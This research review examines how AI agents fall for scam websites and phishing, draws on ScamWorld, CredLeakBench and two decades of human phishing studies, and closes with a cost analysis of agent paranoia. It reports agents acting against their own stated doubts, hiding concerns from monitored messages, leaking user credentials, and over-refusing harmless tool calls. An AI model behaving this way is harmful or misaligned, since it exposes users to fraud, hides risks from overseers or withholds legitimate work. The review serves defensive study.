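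Few agents looked for more evidence. Deceived agents took a median of two actions between the warning sign's first appearance and their final action, and only 13 of the 492 opened a page with terms, reviews, contact details or information about the company. But only 88 of the 1,700 successful agents opened such a page, so they rarely avoided the fraud by doing extra research.

In 164 of the 220 attempts with a specific risk, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any of the messages it wrote alongside its actions. A person or program monitoring only those messages would have seen no sign of the concern.

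### Right answers before the evidence

Some agents also stopped for reasons that had little to do with the particular fraud. In 817 of the 1,700 detected attempts, the agent stopped before any of the decisive evidence appeared on screen. The share of detected attempts that ended this early was 34 per cent for Gemini and 62 per cent for Luna and Kimi. More than half of the detected attempts ended before the agent had navigated anywhere.

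The agents may have had good reason to make these early stops. A scam site may show invented endorsements or an odd address on its first page, and the agents weren't stopping everywhere, since they completed nearly all of the legitimate tasks. But some fake trust signals, such as made-up reviews and seals, appeared only on the scam sites, so an agent could score well by reacting to them without understanding how the site took people's money.

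The same problem affects the 97 per cent figure. When asked for a verdict on a sample of 80 scam sites, every model pointed to fake trust signals on nearly all of them, but named the actual method of fraud on only 33 to 51 per cent. An agent that finds a site untrustworthy without identifying how the fraud works has less information to act on when it reaches an otherwise normal checkout page.

Suspecting a test could also have made the models more cautious. In 70 per cent of its attempts, Gemini speculated that it was being evaluated. Removing every attempt in which a model mentioned an evaluation changed each deception and detection rate by at most 8 percentage points.

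### What made agents more careful

Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with changes to the instructions or to what the agent could see. They used Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen for most of these tests and compared each changed attempt with the same model's original attempt. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Change | Deceived | Detected | Matched attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning in the request | −24 | +25 | 1,131 |
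| Agent told that payments are real and irreversible | −1 | +2 | 1,131 |
| Web address hidden | +2 | −2 | 966 |
| Fake trust signals removed | +5 | −5 | 237 |
| Other websites allowed | +1 | −5 | 80 |

The warning said that some websites may be scams and told the agent to check before paying or sharing details. It cut the deception rate for these three models from about 25 per cent to almost zero. On tasks involving payments, the rate fell from 34 to 2 per cent. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 percentage points, and Qwen accounted for four of the five lost tasks. On these sites the benefit far outweighs the loss, though this depends on the legitimate sites being fairly easy to recognise.

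Telling the agents that their payments were real had almost no net effect. 77 attempts changed from deceived to detected, but 61 changed the other way. Many of these decisions could evidently go either way on a second attempt, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how a model will treat a particular site.

Hiding the address made little difference in either experiment. When the agents were asked for a verdict, hiding it lowered identification by 4 points. Only 3.2 per cent of the replies that flagged a site relied on the address alone. This is worrying for impersonation, because the agents relied less on the domain than on the page's content, which the scammer controls.

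Removing the fake reviews, seals and team pages seemed to make the scams slightly more successful, although the effect was not statistically conclusive. If the effect is real, these features deterred agents more than they reassured them. Letting agents consult other websites did not help because they did not do so. Kimi and Qwen had access to a search engine and site-checking services in 100 attempts and never opened one.

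### Personal data and suspected scams

Agents can hand over personal data as well as money, although ScamWorld found a low rate for passwords. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, gave four models a user's personal details and sent the models to 91 fake sites. When the models had no privacy guidance, critical data such as a US social security number, payment card or password reached the attacker in 54.5 per cent of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 61 per cent with GPT-5 mini, 82 per cent with Llama 4 Scout and 93 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

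The researchers then tried a privacy reminder, a phishing checklist and an instruction to stop before any submission and consider whether the site was safe. The instruction to stop reduced the overall rate from 73 to 49 per cent. Even with that instruction, agents that had voiced suspicion submitted critical data in 35.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 66.1 per cent for those that had not. Some reasoned that they had done their due diligence, or that the form was marked as secure.

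These percentages do not show that suspicion prevented any submissions, because agents may have voiced suspicion mainly on cruder sites. The quotation in the title comes from an agent that had already submitted the data. If the 35.9 per cent includes many such cases, part of the gap reflects agents that became suspicious only after submitting.

Roy and colleagues report no leaks on ten benign sites that asked for the same information, and conclude that agents do not simply fill in every form. This result is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a leak. If a leak means that data reached an attacker, a benign site could not have produced one. If any submission counts as a leak, the agents failed to provide information that legitimate sites needed.

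Newer models also give away passwords when logging in is the task itself. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a link, the user's account details and a request to sign in to a fictional service. When the link led to a phishing site, the share of runs in which a model submitted the details ranged from 20 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 77 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5.6 Luna submitted them in 50 per cent of runs, although it fell for only 6 per cent of the credential phishing in ScamWorld.

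Some of those pages had the correct address but an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning, so they were not impostors in the usual sense. Excluding both kinds, the figures are about 43 per cent for Luna and about 12 per cent for Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely verified a destination unless prompted, and treated the link they received as authorised.

Luna's failures were partly due to missing information. Without added guidance, it had no official address to compare with the link, and it could not have remembered one for a fictional company. It therefore had little basis for suspicion, and was not ignoring a suspicion when it went ahead. It withheld the details from 17 per cent of the phishing pages and 14 per cent of the genuine ones, so it barely distinguished them. When it was given the official address and told to compare, it withheld them from 80 per cent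 of the phishing pages and 8 per cent of the genuine ones.

### Was there no doubt until someone asked?

One explanation for the gap is that agents do not consider fraud until a question or warning brings it up. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *AURA-Eval*, which used tasks with accidental risks instead of scams. Across 20 models, agents that acted unsafely had most often noticed no risk and carried out the request. Agents that recognised a risk generally acted more safely, although Llama 3.1 8B still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the consequences.

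In ScamWorld, agents expressed some concern in 72 per cent of the failures, so a lack of doubt can explain only a minority of them. The warning turned deceived attempts into detected ones in 146 of the 155 cases where the agent had named no specific risk, and in 130 of the 132 where it had named one. If the warning had worked only by raising doubt, it should have done much less for agents that already had some. Roy and colleagues' instruction to stop and consider the site's safety explicitly raised doubt, but many agents still submitted the data.

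### Did the user's request outweigh the doubt?

Deference to the task explains these cases better. On this account, the agent notices a problem but treats the request as an order to continue, which *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calls "request-primacy". In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would be unsafe and unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, then wrote that it should create the partition as requested. The paper also describes a "thought-action disconnect", in which an agent recommends a safer command and then runs the unsafe one without giving a reason. The nine models tested pursued goals blindly in 81 per cent of tasks on average, but the researchers had refined the tasks to provoke this behaviour, and the models are now old.

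Deference would explain why a one-sentence warning stopped agents that were already suspicious. The warning was part of the user's request, so checking the site became part of the task, and stopping no longer meant disobeying. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar change when they asked agents to sort an inbox without mentioning any login. Claude Opus 4.8 then leaked data in 2 per cent of phishing runs, down from 31 per cent with an explicit request to log in, but it also left 88 per cent of the legitimate requests undone, up from 7 per cent. The explicit request had apparently made it more willing to log in whether or not the site was legitimate.

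Having a separate copy of the model check an agent's actions also helps. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested older models on 328 risky situations. The models recognised more than 98 per cent of the risks in a short description and 60 to 88 per cent in a full record of an agent's actions, but as agents they acted safely in only 5 to 26 per cent of cases. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each proposed action raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action from 18 to 80 per cent. These figures exaggerate the gap between recognising risks and acting safely, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already acted dangerously. Every situation was risky, so the test did not measure how often the critic raises false alarms.

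There is some evidence of a similar separation between judgement and action inside the models. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models in situations where a policy forbade an action that the agent could carry out. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states during explicit safety judgements could still detect safety information while the models were choosing actions. However, shifting the internal states in the direction that pushed judgements towards "block" had only 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on the preferred action as an equally large shift designed to change the action itself. None of the situations involved scam websites, but the result shows how a model can make a correct judgement that has little influence on its behaviour. An agent that defers to the user may therefore not be deliberately weighing the user's wishes,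 even when it describes its behaviour that way.

### Did the agents ignore the stakes?

A third possibility is that agents never weigh their suspicion against what the user could lose. A small doubt should be enough to stop an irreversible payment, even if it would not justify abandoning a harmless search. The instruction about real payments failed, which supports this explanation unless the agents already assumed the payments were real.

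Shang and colleagues changed the stakes more systematically. When they removed any chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. An agent that weighed the stakes should have become more careful. However, in one of their examples, the user had also approved the action before becoming unavailable, so deference to the user could explain that case equally well.

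The gap between payments and passwords in ScamWorld shows that agents treat some losses differently. They seem to follow a fixed rule about secrets more than they judge how much harm each action could do, since a large transfer to a stranger can do more harm than a stolen password. CredLeakBench suggests that agents break even this rule when the user asks for a login. ScamWorld did not vary the sum at risk on otherwise identical sites, which would test more directly whether agents become harder to fool as the possible loss grows.

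## How do people fare, and what has training done for them?

People also fall for frauds they could have recognised, and researchers have studied why for about twenty years. Their results give a rough standard for judging agents. They also provide evidence on whether training can help, since some lessons have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake.

### Convincing websites

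Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, asked 22 university students and staff to judge 19 websites, 12 of which were fake. The participants knew that any site might be fake, and they could click around freely. On average they classified 11.6 sites correctly, while guessing at random would have averaged 9.5. The table shows some of the sites.

| Website | Status | What was unusual | Wrong verdicts (%) |
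|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of the West | Fake | "vv" instead of "w" in the address | 91 |
| PayPal | Fake | Simulated address bar and security signs | 81 |
| E*Trade | Genuine | Another company's address, plain design | 77 |
| PayPal | Fake | "paypal-signin03.com" | 59 |
| Capital One | Genuine | Another company's address, plain design | 50 |
| Yahoo | Fake | "yahoo-security" in the address, many personal questions | 23 |

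Over all 19 sites, participants caught 53 per cent of the fakes and rejected 25 per cent of the genuine sites. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.3. Even people who were looking for fakes could barely tell them from genuine sites, and they were somewhat reluctant to call a site fake. They also distrusted honest companies that hosted a page at an unfamiliar address. The models Mashood and Nabeel tested made a similar mistake, rejecting most of the domains that brands really owned.

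The fake Bank of the West site copied the real one completely, including an animated bear that one participant thought would be too much work to reproduce. Six people clicked on a security company's logo, which opened a genuine page about the real bank's certificate. Any website can link to that page, so they had checked the real bank's site rather than the one in front of them. One person who accepted the fake had an account at the bank and expert knowledge of security.

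The five participants who judged sites only by what was on the page, and never looked at the address bar, got the five lowest scores. One man scored 18 out of 19, largely because he didn't rely on appearance. He opened a second browser window, typed in the addresses himself and compared the results. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since those who accepted the fake bank rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while the two who rejected it averaged 3.0.

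A larger experiment, *Deceit and Deception*, also found that people gave high ratings to an address such as "www-wellsfargo.com" when the address suited the page. Endorsement logos made sites at deceptive addresses more believable, but too much talk of security made pages less believable. Similarly, the word "secure" gave away a fraudulent link in one of the agent experiments.

### Messages that fit the recipient's life

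*Social Phishing* (Jagatic and colleagues, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment on Indiana University students. The researchers collected lists of friends from public social network pages, then sent students an email with a forged sender address so that it seemed to come from a friend. The email linked to a page outside the university that asked for the student's university password. Of the students who got this email, 72 per cent entered a valid username and password, compared with 16 per cent of those who got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

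The difference was largest among science students. None of the 17 who heard from a stranger gave up a password, but 77 of the 96 who heard from a "friend" did. A coding error also sent 260 students a forwarded message that they had supposedly written themselves and that greeted them by someone else's name, and 139 of them still entered their passwords.

The forged message showed the same sender's address as a real one would, but the web address was plainly wrong, and the students could have seen it. Jagatic and colleagues conclude that the social context led people to overlook such clues. The researchers had chosen targets with a lot of public information about them, so the 72 per cent figure doesn't apply to students in general.

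A phishing email can also fit its recipient without naming a friend. The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates how hard a phishing email is to detect, using the number of visible warning signs and how well the email's story matches the recipient's work. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found support for the scale as a measure of difficulty.

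Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten simulated phishing emails at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, and found that success rates varied widely with the story each email told. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. Rates differed even between emails on similar topics, as only 7.6 per cent fell for one about enrolling for benefits. A click rate therefore means little unless the email that produced it is known.

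### Discernment, caution and confidence

Click rates and quiz scores don't separate the ability to recognise phishing from general caution. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, measured the two separately in two online experiments, where people either judged whether an email was phishing or decided what to do with it. People behaved cautiously, but were so poor at telling phishing from legitimate emails that they were still vulnerable. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. More confident people were more willing, but they were also somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart, so their trust was partly justified.

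A person's confidence in a particular verdict may not indicate whether it is correct. Unchit, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment*, showed ten emails to 57 pupils and staff at an American high school. Participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 on average when they caught a phishing email and 3.78 when they missed one.

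In the experiment reported in *Email fraud*, average accuracy was 68 per cent and nobody got every answer right. The most convincing phishing emails had a consistent design and claimed to come from well-known companies such as PayPal. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, were slightly better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. Most personality measures had no consistent link with performance.

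It is unclear how much such tests reveal about behaviour outside them. *Replication* (Canfield et al., 2017) compared people's performance on a signal detection task with records from their own computers. The scores were unrelated to whether the computers held malicious software or files, or had visited malicious addresses. The task may still measure discernment, since many other things affect whether a computer gets infected. But the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks for agents too, which nobody has compared with real losses.

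### People who know what the test is about

People taking a phishing quiz usually know that some of the emails are fake, a warning they don't get when reading their ordinary email. *Phishing for the Truth* (Parsons et al., 2013) tested what difference this makes. Participants played an office worker managing a set of emails, and only half knew that the experiment was about phishing. Those who knew took longer to decide and handled the phishing emails better. They were better at distinguishing phishing from genuine emails, not just more inclined to call an email fake.

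A person's measured d′ can change with the situation. People can know how to recognise a fake without using that knowledge, and a hint that fakes are present can make them look at the evidence.

Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2024) found a related problem while preparing the experiment with 19 students reported in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails*. In a trial run, they asked people how legitimate each email seemed. This question made people pick a verdict at once and then look for reasons to support it. The researchers instead asked how people felt on receiving the email, and participants then behaved more naturally.

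*SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) reviews 45 studies of why people fall for phishing and notes that laboratory participants may be more cautious than usual because they know someone is watching, or less cautious because nothing bad can happen to them. Simulated attacks on people at work avoid both problems but yield little data per person. They also usually leave out genuine emails, so they can't measure false alarms.

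### Why believing by default usually works

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, explains why people need such a hint. It holds that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They start to consider it only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Even then, they accuse the speaker of lying only if the evidence is strong enough. Levine argues that people rarely catch lies from the liar's manner and more often discover them later, through outside evidence or a confession.

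This sounds gullible, but it suits a world in which most messages are honest and a few people tell most of the lies. If p is the share of fakes, a person's overall accuracy is

A = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F),

where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The participants in *Why Phishing Works* had an H of 0.53 and an F of 0.25. If one website in a hundred were fake, people with those rates would be right about 75 per cent of the time, while someone who believed every site would be right 99 per cent of the time. Inspecting everything with weak discernment produces far more errors than it prevents.

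The kind of error matters as well as accuracy, since losing one's savings is much worse than needlessly avoiding an honest shop. The formula also shows that a test with many fake sites can make trusting by default look foolish. In the actual experiment, 12 of the 19 sites were fake, so someone who believed everything would have got only 37 per cent right.

The default becomes dangerous because attackers can succeed even when they are rare. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) had people process emails in a simulated clerical job and varied the share that were attacks. An individual attack was more likely to succeed when attacks were rarest. This may be partly sensible, because someone who expects almost no attacks should want stronger evidence before reacting to one. But it also means that a filter that stops most attacks may make people worse at catching the rest.

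### Lessons that people chose to take

Early research on training was encouraging. Sheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University created *Anti-Phishing Phil*, a game in which a young fish decides which worms are safe to eat. Each worm carries a web address, and the player learns which part of the address shows who controls the site. People judged websites more accurately after playing than before.

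Greater suspicion could have produced that improvement. *Teaching Johnny Not to Fall for Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2010) therefore used signal detection theory to compare the game with existing training materials. The existing materials mainly made people more suspicious, whereas the game made them better at telling genuine sites from fake ones. Lessons about threats easily teach people to see threats in harmless things, which the researchers had identified as one of the central difficulties of security education.

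The game taught a rule based on a feature that distinguishes most fake sites from real ones, and it let players practise on both. But the participants had agreed to take part, paid attention to the lesson, and knew what the test was about. Employees deciding whether to click on a link during a working day may behave quite differently.

### Training in the middle of a working day

Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who falls for one a page explaining the mistake. Kumaraguru and colleagues helped develop the method on the theory that people learn best right after an error.

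Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training for 15 months on more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails in random order. Half saw a training page when they fell for one, and the other half did not. The half without the training page took 2,155 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password. The half with it took 2,730, or 27 per cent more.

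One possible reason the training backfired is that it gave employees a false sense of security. Among those who answered a questionnaire and remembered the training page, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. The researchers stress that they tested only one form of voluntary training, so their result doesn't show that every kind backfires.

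Warnings worked much better than lessons. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those whose simulated emails carried a short warning and 893 for those with a detailed one. The difference between the short and detailed warnings was not statistically significant. However, the company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails. In ordinary use, some would appear on legitimate messages, and people might learn to ignore them.

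Ho and colleagues ran a similar trial with 19,789 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message. The table gives the percentage of recipients who clicked, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Login to an account | 3.4 | 1.1 |
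| Shared document (DocuSign) | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Building evacuation | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Dress code | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Across all ten emails, training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. This effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of employees had clicked on at least one link, up from under 10 per cent after the first month. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

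One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 per cent of visits to the page ended immediately, and users completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Embedded training also reaches only the people who fail, typically about a tenth of staff in a given month, although many of the rest will fall for a later email. Rozema and Davis tried to reproduce the earlier findings on a large scale and again found that training did not work.

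### Does interactive training help?

Interactive training may have helped in the San Diego study. Two of the four formats asked employees questions about an example email instead of showing them a static page of advice. Employees who had completed at least one of these interactive sessions had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than those who had received interactive training without completing it. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failure.

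Conscientiousness could explain this result, since conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues reply that the same pattern should then have appeared with static pages, and it didn't. That is some evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because the two formats may have selected different people. Finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, while finishing a static one meant scrolling down and clicking a button.

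Even if the whole effect is real, it is modest. A 19 per cent reduction in the odds would lower an employee's chance of failing from 12 per cent, roughly the average for the trained groups, to about 10 per cent. On the vacation email, the chance would fall from about 31 to 26 per cent. That is worth having if it costs little, but an attacker who writes to everyone would still fool many people.

### Reminders and suspicion

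If hardly anyone reads the lesson, something else may explain the small gains. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 4,554 employees that separated the content of the training from its effect as a reminder. Some employees who failed a test received training material. Others received only a message about the consequences of failing again, with no advice on spotting phishing. The message protected people at least as well as the training.

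The researchers conclude that embedded training works by periodically reminding people of the threat. Even the employees who fell for the most emails said the material had taught them little that was new or useful. Forcing those employees to complete the training did not significantly help, and neither did rewards for reporting phishing. Sending the material a day later worked as well as sending it at once, which is evidence against the idea that people must learn right after the mistake. The conclusion about reminders agrees with the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, in which people did better simply because they knew what to look out for.

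These workplace trials all measured only responses to fake emails, so they cannot show whether training made people better at telling fake emails from real ones or just more suspicious of all emails.

Greater suspicion may still be useful, even if it doesn't make people better at telling attacks from legitimate emails. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, found that changing people's readiness to treat emails as legitimate had a greater net benefit than improving their discernment. That result depends on how much harm missed attacks and rejected messages do.

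The games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* aim to counter misinformation by having players use common tricks of manipulation. Earlier studies reported that players rated false news as less reliable after playing, and researchers mistook this for better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data with a method from signal detection theory and found that players had become more inclined to call any news false, but no better at telling true from false. These games dealt with news, not impersonation, but a developer who tested a trained agent only on fraud could also mistake general suspicion for an ability to recognise fraud.

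### How people and agents compare

Studies have rarely tested people and agents on the same fakes. The closest attempt is *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), which tested both on the same kinds of email. Its 112 human participants were each sent an email offering something from Starbucks. The click rate was 19 to 28 per cent for ordinary phishing emails, 30 to 44 per cent for emails written by GPT-4, and 69 to 79 per cent for emails written by a person using a guide to deception.

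The researchers also showed four emails of each kind to chatbots. The best chatbot, an early version of Claude, recognised one of the four emails that GPT-4 wrote when asked about the email's intent, and all four when asked how likely the email was to be suspicious. The comparison between people and chatbots is loose, because the people decided whether to click while the chatbots only gave an opinion. The models are also long out of date, and four emails are too few for reliable percentages.

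In all the other comparisons, people and models were tested on different materials. ScamWorld has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether people would do better or worse than its agents on the same websites. People's d′ of 0.8 in *Why Phishing Works* is lower than the values of 2 to 4 that recent models reached on phishing emails, but the tests differed in too many ways to conclude that models are better than people. The pattern of mistakes can still be compared, with care.

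**Surface cues.** People and agents both rely heavily on what a page contains. Many people ignored the address bar, and hiding the address made little difference to the agents in ScamWorld. But trust signals may affect the two in opposite ways. Endorsement logos made fake sites more believable to people, while removing fake reviews and seals seemed, if anything, to make scams more successful against agents.

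People and agents may also differ in how they respond to famous brands. People found emails that claimed to come from well-known companies the most convincing, whereas the agents that Varonis tested consistently spotted attempts to imitate Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Models also usually read an address as text rather than as an image, so they may confuse "vv" with "w" less often than people do. An agent that works from screenshots could lose that advantage.

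**Context.** Both people and agents can be fooled by a message that fits into their life or work. The students trusted a friend's name and hospital staff clicked on news about their vacations, while several models missed phishing emails that presented a request as part of work already under way. The OpenClaw agent that sent customer records to a supposed colleague made much the same mistake as the students. But none of these agent tests repeated the experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, in which the same message came from either a friend or a stranger. That experiment would be easy to run with an agent that has access to old correspondence.

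People and agents both do better when someone raises the possibility of fraud, though perhaps for different reasons. In the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, raising it made people better at telling what was fraudulent from what was genuine. In ScamWorld, most of the deceived agents had already voiced some concern, and at least one model seemed to need stronger evidence to abandon a task than to answer a question. Participants in the experiments by Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis had nearly the opposite problem, since they acted cautiously but could not tell which emails called for caution.

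Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, devised a test in which people judged 40 emails, some genuine and some phishing. For each email, they recorded how malicious it seemed to the person and whether the person would keep it, bin it or look for more information. Giving agents the same emails would show whether agents and people differ in what they notice or in what they do about it.

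Reminders also help both people and agents, but by very different amounts. Three models fell for almost no scams after the one-sentence warning in ScamWorld, while training lowered failures among hospital staff by less than 2 points. But the agents received their warning with the task, while a month could pass between an employee's lesson and the next fake email. The warnings that Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun placed on the emails themselves are a fairer comparison. They cut dangerous actions by about two thirds.

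People miss more attacks when attacks are rare. An agent that starts each task afresh can't learn from a long run of honest messages that fraud is unusual, so it shouldn't become careless in the same way. It might still do so within one long session, or if it keeps a memory between tasks. It may also have learned from its training how common to expect fraud to be. The main tests of agents don't show whether rarity affects them, because the tests contained far more fraud than real life does. About half of the emails in AgentPhishing and most of the websites in ScamWorld were fraudulent.

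Fatigue did not explain the failures of training at work, so agents gain less than one might expect from not getting tired between tasks. Employees in San Diego completed 23 per cent of their first training sessions and 24 per cent of later ones, and employees in the 15-month experiment kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate. Time pressure is a better-supported explanation for people's mistakes, and agents face nothing similar unless their developers limit how many steps they may take. Even so, the agents in ScamWorld rarely used the time they had to look for more evidence.

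**Shared flaws.** People differ from one another, and a company can take advantage of that. If each employee reports a phishing email with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n recipients reports it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A workforce can detect an attack even if most individuals miss it. In the 15-month experiment, even the least active group, employees who used computers only for specialised tasks, reported 7.6 per cent of the simulated emails. With 100 such recipients, the formula gives a chance above 99.9 per cent that at least one reports the email. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes, and Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that a company could use the reports to stop a campaign before it had reached everyone.

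A hundred copies of one model give much less protection, because their mistakes are not independent. An email that exploits a weakness in the model will probably work on most of the copies, and an attacker can refine it privately on their own copy. The copies still don't behave identically, since many decisions in ScamWorld changed when the same model tried again. Using several different models would help somewhat, but some scam websites fooled every model in ScamWorld, and phishing emails adapted to one model often worked on another.

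The same uniformity makes agents easier to correct. A developer who finds a flaw can change how every copy behaves by changing the model once, though the change could also make them all worse. By contrast, a hospital has to persuade some 20,000 people to each read a training page that most of them close within seconds.

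## How much suspicion is too much?

We can reasonably call an agent paranoid if it often refuses to deal with genuine parties, asks the user needless questions, accuses honest people of fraud or treats real surroundings as fake. This definition covers only behaviour, so an agent that doubts every email in its reasoning but handles the honest ones properly doesn't count as paranoid.

These faults appear only when the agent meets something genuine, so a test containing only impostors can't reveal them. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether tool calls were safe to run. It blocked 78 per cent of the malicious calls and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Its d′ was about −0.1, so blocking four calls in five at random would have worked just as well.

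### When impostors are rare

Even a discerning agent raises mostly false alarms if impostors are rare enough. Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 involves an impostor, and that an agent has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 100,000 encounters, it meets 100 impostors and flags 95 of them. It also meets 99,900 genuine parties and flags 4,995 of those. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2 in 100. If π is the share of encounters that involve an impostor, the chance that an alarm is right is

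πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

This agent is fairly good, with a d′ of 3.3, close to the best that recent models achieved on phishing emails. If it raised its threshold until half of its alarms were correct, it would catch only half of the impostors with the same d′. To keep catching 95 per cent of them with half of its alarms correct, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent and a d′ of about 4.8.

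The share of impostors differs greatly from place to place. About 12 per cent of the skills that Koi Security audited on ClawHub were malicious, and at that rate the same agent's alarms would be right 72 per cent of the time. A level of suspicion that suits an unmoderated marketplace would be a nuisance among tools a company has already approved.

Small tests can't show whether a false alarm rate is low enough. An agent that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest websites has about a 7 per cent chance of flagging none of the 53 in ScamWorld. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 genuine cases with no false alarms. False alarms also add up over a long job. If an agent judges 20 genuine tools, pages and senders, and its errors are independent, a rate of 5 per cent means at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of such jobs.

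### When is a question worth asking?

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Let p be the chance that a particular party is an impostor, k the cost of a needless question, and L the loss that asking would avoid. With probability 1 − p the party is genuine and the question wastes k. With probability p the party is an impostor and the question saves L. Asking pays on average when

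pL > (1 − p)k, or equivalently p > k/(k + L).

If a needless question costs the user $0.50 and the impostor would take $500, the agent should ask when the chance of an impostor is above 0.5/500.5, or about 0.1 per cent. After an alarm from the agent in the example, that chance is 1.9 per cent, so the agent should ask, even though the party will nearly always be genuine. Without an alarm, the chance is about 0.005 per cent and the agent should go ahead. If only $10 were at stake, the threshold would be 4.8 per cent, and the agent should not ask even after an alarm.

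Refusing costs more than asking when the party is genuine. Suppose the user loses $20 whenever the agent refuses a task with a genuine party. The table compares four policies over 1,000 encounters, including one with an impostor, assuming users always answer questions correctly.

| Policy | Needless questions or refusals | Their cost | Expected loss to impostors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
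| Always ask | 999 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Ask after an alarm | 50 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| Refuse after an alarm | 50 | $999 | $25 | $1,024 |

Asking after an alarm cuts the total by nine tenths, while refusing after the same alarm costs twice as much as never being suspicious at all. An agent that refuses should therefore wait for stronger evidence. Under the standard signal detection model, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

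c = ln[(1 − π)k / (πL)] / d′,

where k is the cost of the needless response, whether a question or a refusal. For the $0.50 question this gives a c of almost exactly 0, which the example agent already has. For the $20 refusal it gives about 1.1. With that criterion, the agent would catch 70 per cent of impostors, refuse 0.3 per cent of genuine parties and cost about $207 in total. The same agent thus needs one level of caution for asking and another for refusing.

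By this rule, Claude Sonnet 5 was right to ask when an impostor copied a tool's whole listing. The one-sentence warning in ScamWorld is harder to judge. It stopped about 24 in 100 scams and lost about 3 in 100 honest tasks. If 1 website in 1,000 were a scam, it would lose about 125 honest tasks for each scam it stopped. The warning could still be worthwhile if the scams were expensive and the lost tasks trivial.

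### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that users read the questions. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, warn that repeated security prompts cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without checking them. If users catch an impostor only a fraction r of the times they are asked about one, the threshold becomes k/(k + rL). With r at 0.1, it rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. r probably falls as the agent asks more often, so each needless question makes later ones less useful. The policy of always asking would therefore do worse in practice than it does in the table.

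The agent also needs a realistic estimate of p. A threshold of 0.1 per cent is useful only if the agent can tell a risk of 0.01 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and tests with a few dozen emails or websites can't measure whether it can. A question can cost far more than 50 cents if the user is asleep and the whole job has to wait until morning.

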